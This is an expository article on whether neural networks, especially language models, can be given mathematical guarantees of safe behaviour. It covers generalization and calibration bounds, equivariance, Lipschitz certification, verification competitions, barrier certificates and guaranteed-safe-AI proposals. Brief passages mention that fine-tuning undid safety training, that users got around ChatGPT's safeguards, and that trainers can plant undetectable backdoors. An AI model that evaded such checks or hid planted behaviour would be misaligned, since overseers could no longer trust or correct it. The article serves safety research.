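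With an ordinary choice of P, rescaling changes the bound. If P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1, with P centred on zero and Q on the trained weights, KL is half the squared length of those weights. It is 4 for (2, 2) and about 80,000 for (400, 0.01). But the inequality holds for every Q at once, so one can remove this dependence on scale by rescaling the weights to the equivalent setting with the lowest bound before adding the noise. Comparing distributions over functions instead of weights also removes it, and never increases KL.

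Dziugaite and Roy obtained one of the first informative error bounds for a neural network in 2017. For a simplified digit-recognition task, they guaranteed an error of at most 16.1 per cent, while the measured error was 3.4 per cent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). Their bound guaranteed that a compressed model's first choice of next token would be wrong at most about 96 per cent of the time. This is informative because random guessing would be wrong more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but it is far too weak to certify good behaviour.

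The learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, measures how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like

c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. A smooth, reversible change of the weights can alter c but not λ, so rescaling has no effect.

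In an ordinary statistical model with D parameters that the data determine uniquely, λ is D/2. The model abx has two weights but a λ of only ½, because one direction is redundant. For f(x) = a³x with squared error, λ is ½ if the correct slope is not zero. If it is zero, the loss grows as a⁶ and λ is 1/6.

Bayesian prediction averages over all weight settings in proportion to how plausible the data make them. Its expected excess loss on new data is approximately λ/n, or about 0.0005 for λ = ½ and n = 1,000 examples. Lau, Furman and colleagues developed a way to estimate a local version of λ around trained weights, and tested it on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true value is known. But λ/n applies to Bayesian averages, not to a single network trained by gradient descent, and like the other measures it concerns only average loss.

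### Calibration and unavoidable errors

Calibration links training to outputs more directly. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the statements to which it gives a 70 per cent probability are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses a weak form of calibration to prove that some models must make errors. The proof concerns base models, which have been trained to imitate text but not trained further to be helpful or accurate.

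Divide the plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones. Let p be the distribution of the training text and q the distribution of the model's outputs. Let A be the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The calibration gap is

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

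Training pushes the gap between the model's probability q(A) and the data's probability p(A) towards zero. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities on A by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the cross-entropy loss changes with s at the rate q(A) − p(A). If this rate is not zero, a slight change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached an optimum. Unlike a balance, the identity q(A) = p(A) concerns the outputs themselves, and it holds at the end of training instead of throughout.

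The bound uses the model as a classifier that accepts the outputs in A as valid and rejects the rest. The test for this classifier consists half of training text and half of errors chosen uniformly at random. If its error rate is e, then

2e = (1 − p(A)) + |A ∩ E|/|E|.

Every error in A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the last term is at most q(A ∩ E). The other term, 1 − p(A), is at most 1 − q(A) + δ. Here 1 − q(A) is the model's total probability for rejected outputs. These are errors, with total probability q(E \ A), and valid outputs, with total probability at most |V|/|E|. Adding everything up gives

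q(E) ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

A model must therefore produce errors at least at this rate if it cannot reliably tell valid outputs from errors.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whom the training text never mentions. Of the 365 possible answers, 364 are wrong. Without information about the person, every classifier has an average error rate of ½, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364 − δ, or about 99.7 per cent if δ is zero. A model that guesses every date with equal probability is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is almost exactly this minimum.

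For facts without a pattern, the share that appear only once in the training data estimates how much is missing. If 20 per cent of birthdays in the data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will be wrong on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a related bound for an idealized setting with independent training examples. *Innovation* (2026) restates its conditions, which are that true statements are a small share of the plausible ones and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. The basic form of that bound gives no useful limit if the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

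The 2025 inequality does not depend on the transformer design or on predicting one token at a time. But it is informative only if valid outputs are hard to recognize, errors greatly outnumber them, and δ is small. δ need not be small if the model cannot make the required adjustment or if training stops early.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can remove the last condition because it rewards something other than imitation. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no factual errors. If that answer is rare in the training text, δ is close to 1 and the bound is trivial. Hallucinations are therefore not inevitable for finished assistants. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, post-training raised the calibration error on a set of exam questions from 0.007 to 0.074.

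Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training can also preserve errors, because many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. On such tests, a model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with 60 per cent confidence loses 0.6 points on average.

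This is the clearest case in which an identity of training limits behaviour. But it sets a minimum error rate, whereas a safety guarantee needs a maximum. It also applies only to the total over many outputs, so it cannot be used to identify which answers will be wrong.

### Why averages do not cover rare inputs

Even a perfect estimate of a model's average error rate does not determine its error rate on rare inputs. If the average error rate is ε and a certain type of input has probability π, the error rate on that type can be as high as ε/π, or 100 per cent if π is smaller than ε. With an average error rate of 1 per cent, a type that makes up a tenth of all inputs can have an error rate of at most 10 per cent, but a type that makes up one input in a million can have an error rate of 100 per cent. A service that handles a billion requests a day would receive 1,000 inputs of the rarer type,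 and failing on all of them would raise its average error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Calibration can hide failures in the same way. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to each of its answers on two equally common topics, but is right 90 per cent of the time on one and 50 per cent on the other. It is perfectly calibrated overall but badly overconfident on the second topic.

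The bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If no input becomes more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, the error rate can rise to at most Cε. But no finite C exists if users send inputs that the training distribution never produces. This happens when the earlier linear model, trained only on the input (2, 1), receives (0, 10). Many weight settings have zero average error in training but disagree on the new input. An attacker can make the problem worse by searching for an input that causes a failure and sending it every time, even if it almost never occurs in training.

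## Properties that bound outputs on untested inputs

A guarantee about a particular untested input has to connect that input to something already known. The connection can be a transformation that turns a tested input into the untested one, a short distance between the two, or a rule that maps every safe state of a system to another safe state. Each gives exact bounds for some networks, but all are hard to apply to language models.

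### Symmetries of the inputs

Let g be a transformation of the inputs, such as turning an image by 90 degrees, together with a matching change of the outputs. A network is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every g in a group of transformations.

If a network outlines a tumour in a scan, for example, rotating the scan should rotate the outline with it. If the network only names the type of tissue, rotating the scan should not change the output, and this special case is called invariance. When this holds, f(x) determines f(gx) for each transformation g, so one test covers every transformed copy of x. With quarter turns, one test covers four images. For a network that ignores the order of 10 different inputs, one test covers 10!, or 3,628,800, orderings.

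Designers can build the property in by sharing weights. The network

f(x₁, x₂) = a max(0, px₁ + qx₂) + a max(0, qx₁ + px₂)

returns the same output for (3, 1) and (1, 3) whatever the values of a, p and q, because swapping the inputs only swaps the two terms. No amount of training can break this. In deeper networks it is enough to make each layer equivariant, since f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)). Gallev and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that, under certain identifiability assumptions, this is essentially the only way to build an equivariant network. One can also leave the network as it is and average its outputs over all the transformed copies of an input.

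An ordinary network can keep a symmetry during training if the data have the same symmetry. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and train it on the input (2, 1) and its swapped copy (1, 2), both with desired output 3. With half the squared error summed over the two examples, gradient flow gives

d(w₁ − w₂)/dt = −(w₁ − w₂).

Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and in this case any difference between them decays. Gallev and colleagues describe the general result that, for suitable architectures, symmetric weights remain symmetric under gradient flow on symmetric data.

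For a network's function to stay symmetric during training, its weights have to be symmetric too. Suppose f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ starts with (a₁, b₁) = (2, 2) and (a₂, b₂) = (4, 1). It computes 4x₁ + 4x₂, which treats both inputs alike. On symmetric data the loss has the same slope g with respect to both products, but the first product changes at the rate −8g and the second at −17g because their balances differ. The function therefore loses its symmetry as soon as training begins, and regains it only when the network fits the data.

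### Averages of many networks

Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights can produce equivariance without any restriction on the weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant if the training data include every transformed copy of each example. The ensemble is equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, even though the individual networks generally are not.

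The linear model shows why this is plausible. Under the usual random initialization, the weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, −1) are as likely as their mirror image (−1, 2). These two networks return 5 and −1 for the input (3, 1), and −1 and 5 for (1, 3), so their average is 2 for both inputs. Training on data that includes swapped copies keeps the two networks mirror images, and every network in the infinite ensemble has a mirror image.

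Gerken and Kessel's proof uses the tangent kernel, which stays constant during training in infinitely wide networks. For squared error, the average output after training time t is

μ_t(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))Y,

where k(x) and K are the list and table of kernel values from before, and Y lists the desired outputs. In a fully connected network, transforming both inputs of the kernel leaves its value unchanged. Transforming x therefore has the same effect as applying the reverse transformation to every training input. Because the dataset already contains all the transformed copies, this only reorders the list. If all copies of an example have the same desired output, the new order makes no difference, and μ_t(gx) = μ_t(x).

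*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the theorem to networks of finite width, random batches and randomly chosen transformations. The extended result requires a symmetric distribution of initial weights and a condition on the architecture that most common designs meet.

Real ensembles are finite, so their symmetry is approximate. Gerken and Kessel show that an ensemble of M very wide networks stays within δ of the infinite average on a given input, with probability 1 − ε, if

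M > −(2Σ/δ²) ln(√π ε),

where Σ is the variance of the individual outputs. For Σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 485 networks.

One experiment used networks trained to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid is rotated. On inputs very unlike the training data, the predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied under rotation by about 0.8 per cent of a typical energy, compared with 82 per cent for individual networks. Another experiment used image classifiers trained on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested on handwritten digits. An ensemble of 100 gave the same answer for 15.2 of the 16 orientations on average, compared with 12.8 for single networks trained on the same data.

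All those answers were wrong, because the networks could only choose between types of clothing. Equivariance determines how outputs relate to one another, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. It also hurts performance if the task lacks the symmetry. For example, a classifier that gives the same output when an image is rotated by 180 degrees cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

### Distances between inputs

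A Lipschitz bound L limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Suppose the sign of f decides between two classes, the score for an input is 1.0, and L = 2. The score has to fall by 1.0 before the sign can change, so every input within a distance of 0.5 gets the same answer. With several classes, what counts is the lead of the highest score over the next. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the guaranteed radius for Euclidean distance as

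(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2 L).

Scores of 3.0 and 1.6 with L = 1 give a radius of about 0.99.

If a tested answer is correct, and the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood, the bound guarantees correct answers on the untested inputs there. But each neighbourhood covers little of a large input space. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, a radius of 0.5 describes a cube with sides of 1. Ten tests can then cover a space with one coordinate that ranges from 0 to 10, but a space with 20 such coordinates needs 10²⁰ tests.

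People often compute the radius for each new input as it arrives, which takes one run of the network. The radius shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong answer stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

The main difficulty is finding a small enough L. The usual method multiplies the bounds of the individual layers, where the bound of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The result can be far too large. For example, if one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2, the two layers together change nothing. The true constant is 1, but the product of the layer bounds is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million, for a network that returns its input unchanged. Rescaling the hidden coordinates turns every layer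 into the identity and brings the bound down to 1. The computed bound therefore depends on which weights represent the function, even though the smallest valid L does not.

Certified networks therefore often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the product of the layer bounds stays at 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to train image classifiers with up to 2 billion weights, while most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. The design leaves out attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound, and combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features sideways.

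| Images | Weights | Correct | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same model | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

These radii are Euclidean distances between images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows one colour value of one pixel to change completely. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 pixel image, each value can change by about 1/388, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. The guarantee covers changes that nobody would notice, but not the much larger differences between two photographs of the same object.

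### Verifying a whole region

A verifier tries to prove that the network's output f(x) is outside a set S of unacceptable outputs for every input x in a chosen region X, rather than proving one bound for all inputs. It usually starts by computing the range of values that each neuron can take for inputs in X.

Suppose we want to prove that the output of the earlier network, 3 max(0, x) + 5 max(0, −2x), never exceeds 1.2 when x lies between −0.1 and 0.2. Each neuron can take values from 0 to 0.2, which gives an upper limit of 3 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.6. This limit is too high to prove the claim because it ignores that the two neurons are never active together. We can account for this by splitting the region at x = 0. Only the second neuron is active to the left, where the output is at most 1.0, and only the first is active to the right, where the output is at most 0.6. These bounds prove the claim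 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

This method is called branch and bound. A network with h neurons can have up to 2^h combinations of active and inactive neurons. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that their proofs are valid but they may fail to prove a true claim.

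An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast calculation of ranges on graphics processors. Vibecheck finished close behind. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written by prompting an AI.

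An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The winner's results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Solved | Property proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million weights | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
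| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 3 attention heads | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Hard cases from certified training | convolutional networks | 38 of 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard its instances are to solve. VGG-16 was the largest network, but the tool solved all 18 of its instances, which allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image. The tool did not solve 77 instances for transformers with two or three layers, even though no colour value could change by more than 1/255.

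Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result needs confirmation, because the benchmark excludes instances for which its designers found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks. The winner gave one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. These counts include missing counterexamples. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check. Rounding would still be a problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses approximate numbers.

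Training for robustness makes networks easier to certify but lowers their accuracy. One of the networks that produced the hard cases classifies 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A verifier can prove that its answer stays correct for 66.0 per cent of the images when every colour value may change by up to 2/255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classifies 57.2 per cent correctly and is provably robust to such changes on 35.5 per cent. Ladner and colleagues report that 5 per cent of 60,000 such proof attempts had no result after 1,000 seconds.

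### Invariants that cover all future time

A region of inputs covers one run of the network. A controller runs again and again, and each action affects the next input, so small deviations could add up. An inductive invariant rules this out. It is a set of states I that meets three conditions:

1. The system starts in I.
2. Every step from a state in I leads to a state in I.
3. No state in I is unsafe.

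Consider a vehicle at distance x from the centre of its lane, where any distance above 1 is unsafe. At each step a network chooses a steering action u, and the vehicle moves to x′ = x + u. Suppose a verifier has proved that

|u + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

Let I be the set of positions with |x| ≤ 1, and let the vehicle start there. Since x′ = 0.5x + (u + 0.5x), the next position satisfies

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.2 ≤ 0.7.

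The vehicle is still in I, so the same argument applies at every later step, and a proof about one bounded region of inputs covers them all. Starting from 1, the limits on the vehicle's distance are 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and so on, approaching 0.4. The argument holds even if the network has billions of weights and uses a camera image as well as x. The network's outputs when |x| > 1 don't matter, because the vehicle never gets there.

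The proof assumes that the equation for the vehicle's movement is correct. Its conclusion still holds if wind shifts the vehicle by up to 0.3 per step, since 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. But if the steering is three times as strong as the model assumes, then x′ = x + 3u. At x = 1 the network may choose u = −0.7, which puts the vehicle at −1.1.

A balance meets the first two conditions under gradient flow but fails the third, because its value implies nothing about whether the outputs are safe.

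### Barrier certificates for neural controllers

For complicated systems, engineers often describe the set I with a function B, called a barrier certificate. B is below a threshold on all starting states and above it on all unsafe states, and no step of the system can carry B from below the threshold to above it. In the example, B(x) = |x| works with a threshold of 1. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states a theorem that a system is safe under all the disturbances considered if and only if it has a certificate of this general kind. The theorem does not make the certificate easy to find.

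Researchers now train neural networks to serve as the barrier function B. Training only fits the network to sampled states, and a single violation of the barrier conditions elsewhere could let the system leave the safe region, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) stresses that learned certificates need verification too. The classical test uses the rate at which B changes along the system's path, but a ReLU network has kinks where this derivative does not exist, so the test needs a more general condition there. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the kind of range calculation that the leading network verifiers use.

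The 2026 competition included two benchmarks of this type. In one, tools had to check learned certificates over the entire bounded state space, instead of small neighbourhoods, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 instances, finding six certificates valid and counterexamples to the other six. A learned certificate therefore deserves little trust until it has been checked.

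The other benchmark asked tools to verify a Lyapunov function for a controller of a drone that moves in two dimensions. Such a function decreases along every path, which shows that the drone settles into a steady state. Two tools solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. The proofs apply to a small neural network that approximates the drone's physics, so a guarantee for a real drone would also need a bound on the approximation error. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) addresses the harder case where the equations of motion are unknown.

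### Why language models resist these methods

Nobody has identified a symmetry that captures good conduct, though some partial ones are plausible. For example, changing an applicant's name should usually not affect a loan decision. But swapping "the doctor" and "the lawyer" in a sentence can change what follows from it, and a nurse and a child may need different answers to the same question about drug doses. Even rewording is not a clean symmetry, because a long series of small changes that each seem to preserve the meaning can produce a different request. A model that treated all paraphrases alike could also still give the same harmful answer to each.

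Distance fails for text because a small change, such as adding the word "not", can reverse the meaning, while two texts with no words in common can mean the same thing. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) objects that Lipschitz bounds measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens, not between texts. It adds that the bounds grow too pessimistic from layer to layer, and that enforcing them would prevent attention from focusing sharply on particular tokens, as many tasks require. There are far too many texts to check them all. The paper considers verification practical only where a compact formal rule describes the permitted inputs.

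The competition's sentence benchmark illustrates the limits of current methods. Its designers generated paraphrases of questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and used a language model to convert them into vectors, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers each. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the smallest box around each group of paraphrases. It found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, although the classifiers had been trained to resist such failures. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the vectors.

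An inductive invariant requires a description of how each action changes the world. For the vehicle, this is x′ = x + u. For an agent, the next input depends on how websites, other programs and people respond, and no known equation covers all of them. The third condition also requires a precise list of unsafe states. "More than 1 metre from the centre of the lane" is easy to specify, but no comparable formula exists for misleading a customer or helping someone plan a crime.

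## What an invariant would need in order to constrain behaviour

The invariants described so far fall short in different ways, and each failure suggests something that a useful invariant would need.

### Five requirements

Models with identical behaviour can have completely different balances, so the balance cannot be used to predict what a model will do. An invariant that constrains behaviour must therefore depend on behaviour alone.

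A score on a fixed set of test questions meets this requirement, but it does not constrain the answers to any other questions, as the 100 copies of BERT showed. The invariant must also constrain behaviour on untested inputs.

To constrain behaviour, an invariant must rule out some conduct that matters. The linear equations that a language model's scores satisfy hold for every prompt, but a polite assistant and an abusive one can satisfy the same equations.

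A proof that a network is safe over a whole region of inputs applies to one set of weights, and a single training step can invalidate it. Developers routinely fine-tune models, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning easily undid a model's safety training. An invariant that constrains behaviour must therefore persist through further training or take little compute to recheck.

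Finally, the invariant must be computable for large models. One candidate is the highest probability, over all 20-token prompts, that a model reveals a customer's password. This number depends only on behaviour, covers every such prompt and concerns conduct that matters. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, checking every prompt would take about 10⁶⁸ years at a billion billion prompts per second.

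| Candidate | Depends on behaviour alone | Reaches untested inputs | Excludes conduct that matters | Persists or is cheap to recheck | Computable for large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of a neuron | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Score on a fixed test | yes | no | on the tested inputs | yes | yes |
| Linear equations between scores | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Learning coefficient | not always | on average | no | needs a new estimate | estimates only |
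| Calibration of a base model | yes | on average | no, it implies a minimum error rate | can fail after post-training | estimates only |
| Built-in equivariance | yes | transformed copies | only if a symmetry captures it | yes | yes |
| Lipschitz bound | the smallest bound does, computed bounds do not | nearby inputs | sudden changes of answer | cheap in special designs | in special designs |
| Inductive invariant of a controller | yes | yes | yes | usually needs a new proof | small networks only |
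| Highest chance of a forbidden answer | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

No candidate meets all five requirements. Inductive invariants come closest, but only for small controllers in surroundings that someone can describe with equations.

### Where the list is too strict or too weak

An invariant doesn't have to depend on behaviour *alone* to constrain it. The sharpness of a minimum, for example, varies between weight settings that compute the same function, but a low value still limits the slope of abx. A certificate may depend on the weights as long as it implies something about the outputs, and the balance implies nothing about them.

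Most engineering does not offer certainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. A bound on the probability of failure would suffice for AI too, if it were low enough and applied to the inputs the model actually receives.

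Testing alone rarely gives such a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would still cover a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion. The estimate may also stop being accurate, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. If attackers choose the inputs, the bound has to hold for each input separately, with the decoder's random choices as the only source of randomness.

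The list is too weak for agents. If every action carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions is 63 per cent. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent limited to £1,000 per payment can still pay out £500,000 in 500 payments. A limit on the day's total would rule this out, which no property of a single payment can do.

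Small errors in predictions can accumulate in the same way. If a quantity grows by 1 per cent per step and a model predicts no growth, each one-step prediction is only about 1 per cent off, but after 500 steps the quantity is about 145 times as large as predicted. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, since errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates. An invariant for an agent therefore has to cover the state of the whole loop, including the agent's memory and surroundings.

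### Persistence conflicts with dependence on behaviour

Two of the requirements conflict. The proof of silence showed that a differentiable quantity depending only on outputs cannot stay fixed under gradient flow on every dataset unless it is constant. This is to be expected, because a model that can learn good behaviour from one dataset can usually learn bad behaviour from another. There are four ways around the conflict, each with a drawback.

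A developer can restrict the training data. The linear model that trained only on inputs along (1, 0) kept its prediction for (0, 1) exactly. Knowing which data are safe is much harder for language models, since training on number lists can transmit a preference for owls. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) measures how well one can predict the damage. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, and a forecaster estimates the probability that a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common. The paper's forecaster does well above chance without running the model. Such forecasts help with choosing data, but they are far from a guarantee, and nobody can restrict what other people do with downloaded weights.

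An invariant can also hold in only part of weight space. Take

f(x) = wx + a max(0, b − x)

with inputs between 0 and 1. If b is negative, the neuron is off for every input, so f(x) = wx and f(1) = 2f(½). The derivatives with respect to a and b are then zero, so no dataset with inputs in this range can move b, and the relation between the two outputs is permanent. If b is 0.8, on the other hand, f(1) − 2f(½) equals −0.6a, which training can change. The relation is permanent in the first region only because the neuron there can no longer learn anything.

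The invariant can be an inequality or a preserved set instead of a fixed value. For example, gradient flow preserves the sign of the slope in f(x) = a³x, but finite steps can change it. Starting from a = 0.5, one gradient step with η = 0.1 on the example x = 1 with target −10 takes a to about −0.26. A training program could reject any step that leaves the permitted set, but it would have to check every step.

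The last option is to verify the network after every update. This need not start from scratch if the old proof leaves some margin. The network that steers the vehicle keeps it within 0.7 of the centre of the lane after each step, and the limit is 1, so an update that changes the steering action by at most 0.3 at every position inside the lane cannot break the guarantee. Someone still has to prove that the change is that small at every position, including untested ones.

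### A test case: moral gauge theory

An online post, *Moral gauge theory*, proposes an invariant that would directly concern conduct. Developers often train language models with a reward function, learned from human ratings, that scores each answer but may fail in situations unlike the rated ones. The post, which describes itself as speculative, treats moral frameworks as different coordinate systems, with the aim of finding judgements that are the same in all of them. It uses the mathematics of electromagnetism, where symmetries come with conservation laws, in the hope that similar laws for a reward function would also hold in new situations.

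The proposed invariant describes the reward function, so it does not meet the requirement to depend on the model's behaviour. A model trained on that reward may still act in ways the reward does not favour.

It also has trouble excluding bad conduct. Suppose a judgement is a number φ, equal to 3 for a good action and −3 for an equally bad one. The symmetry of electromagnetism allows φ to be multiplied by any number of the form e^(iα), including −1. The simplest invariant, |φ|², is 9 for both actions, so it doesn't distinguish approval from condemnation. Comparisons between two situations can be invariant under the symmetry, but they require an extra field that translates judgements from one situation to the other. The author agrees that choosing this field is hard and has not specified the symmetry group either, so no such invariant can be computed yet.

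The proposed implementation penalises judgements that lack the invariance. This would enforce the invariance on sampled texts, but judgements of other texts could still lack it. A conservation law for the moral field also wouldn't make a model's conduct persist through training, because gradient descent on the model's weights follows different equations.

As evidence that invariance helps generalization, the post cites small transformers that learn to add numbers on a clock face. They represent numbers as angles. Rotating these angles leaves the scores unchanged only if the rest of the network compensates, which makes the rotation a parameter symmetry. A network that has merely memorized its training examples can have such symmetries too.

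The author suggests a more modest, practical use of the idea, which is to check whether a reward function has the expected invariances, such as giving similar scores to sentences with similar meanings. A large difference in scores would reveal a fault, but a function that passes could still reward harmful advice in every wording.

### What computation rules out

Some writers argue that no search for a behavioural guarantee can succeed. *The Verification Gap*, an online post, argues that universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible and cites Rice's theorem as part of its case. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

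For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if P eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem does not apply to a network with fixed weights and a limited context. Such a network always finishes after a known number of operations and has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can check them one by one. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. Undecidability returns for an idealized agent that can write and run programs with unlimited time and memory, but a time limit removes it. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. A reply in the comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the related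 point that engineers should design systems whose safety they can verify.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed, finite verifier can certify every compliant case of arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the case. Such a verifier can still certify many cases, and a developer can forbid the system to act in cases it cannot certify.

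*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under three strict definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. A system fails the last definition if a person does better at even one task, so a very capable system that sometimes declines to answer could be safe and trusted without contradicting the theorem.

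Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem for finite networks. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviours that no efficient test can find. So no general method can rule out hidden behaviour in every finished model, though a developer who controls the training can keep evidence that an outside inspector lacks.

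### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building guarantees from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the lane example, the world model is the equation x′ = x + u, the specification is the limit |x| ≤ 1, and the verifier provides the proof that the vehicle stays within that limit.

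The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing time increases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate for highly capable systems. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

The scheme addresses the conflict over persistence by having a gatekeeper check each output before it takes effect. Suppose the gatekeeper allows the network's steering action u if |x + u| ≤ 0.7, and otherwise replaces it with u = −x/2. The vehicle then stays in its lane even if wind moves it by 0.3. This holds whatever the network learns later, because the proof does not depend on the network's weights.

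Critics doubt that the approach works outside such simple settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed.

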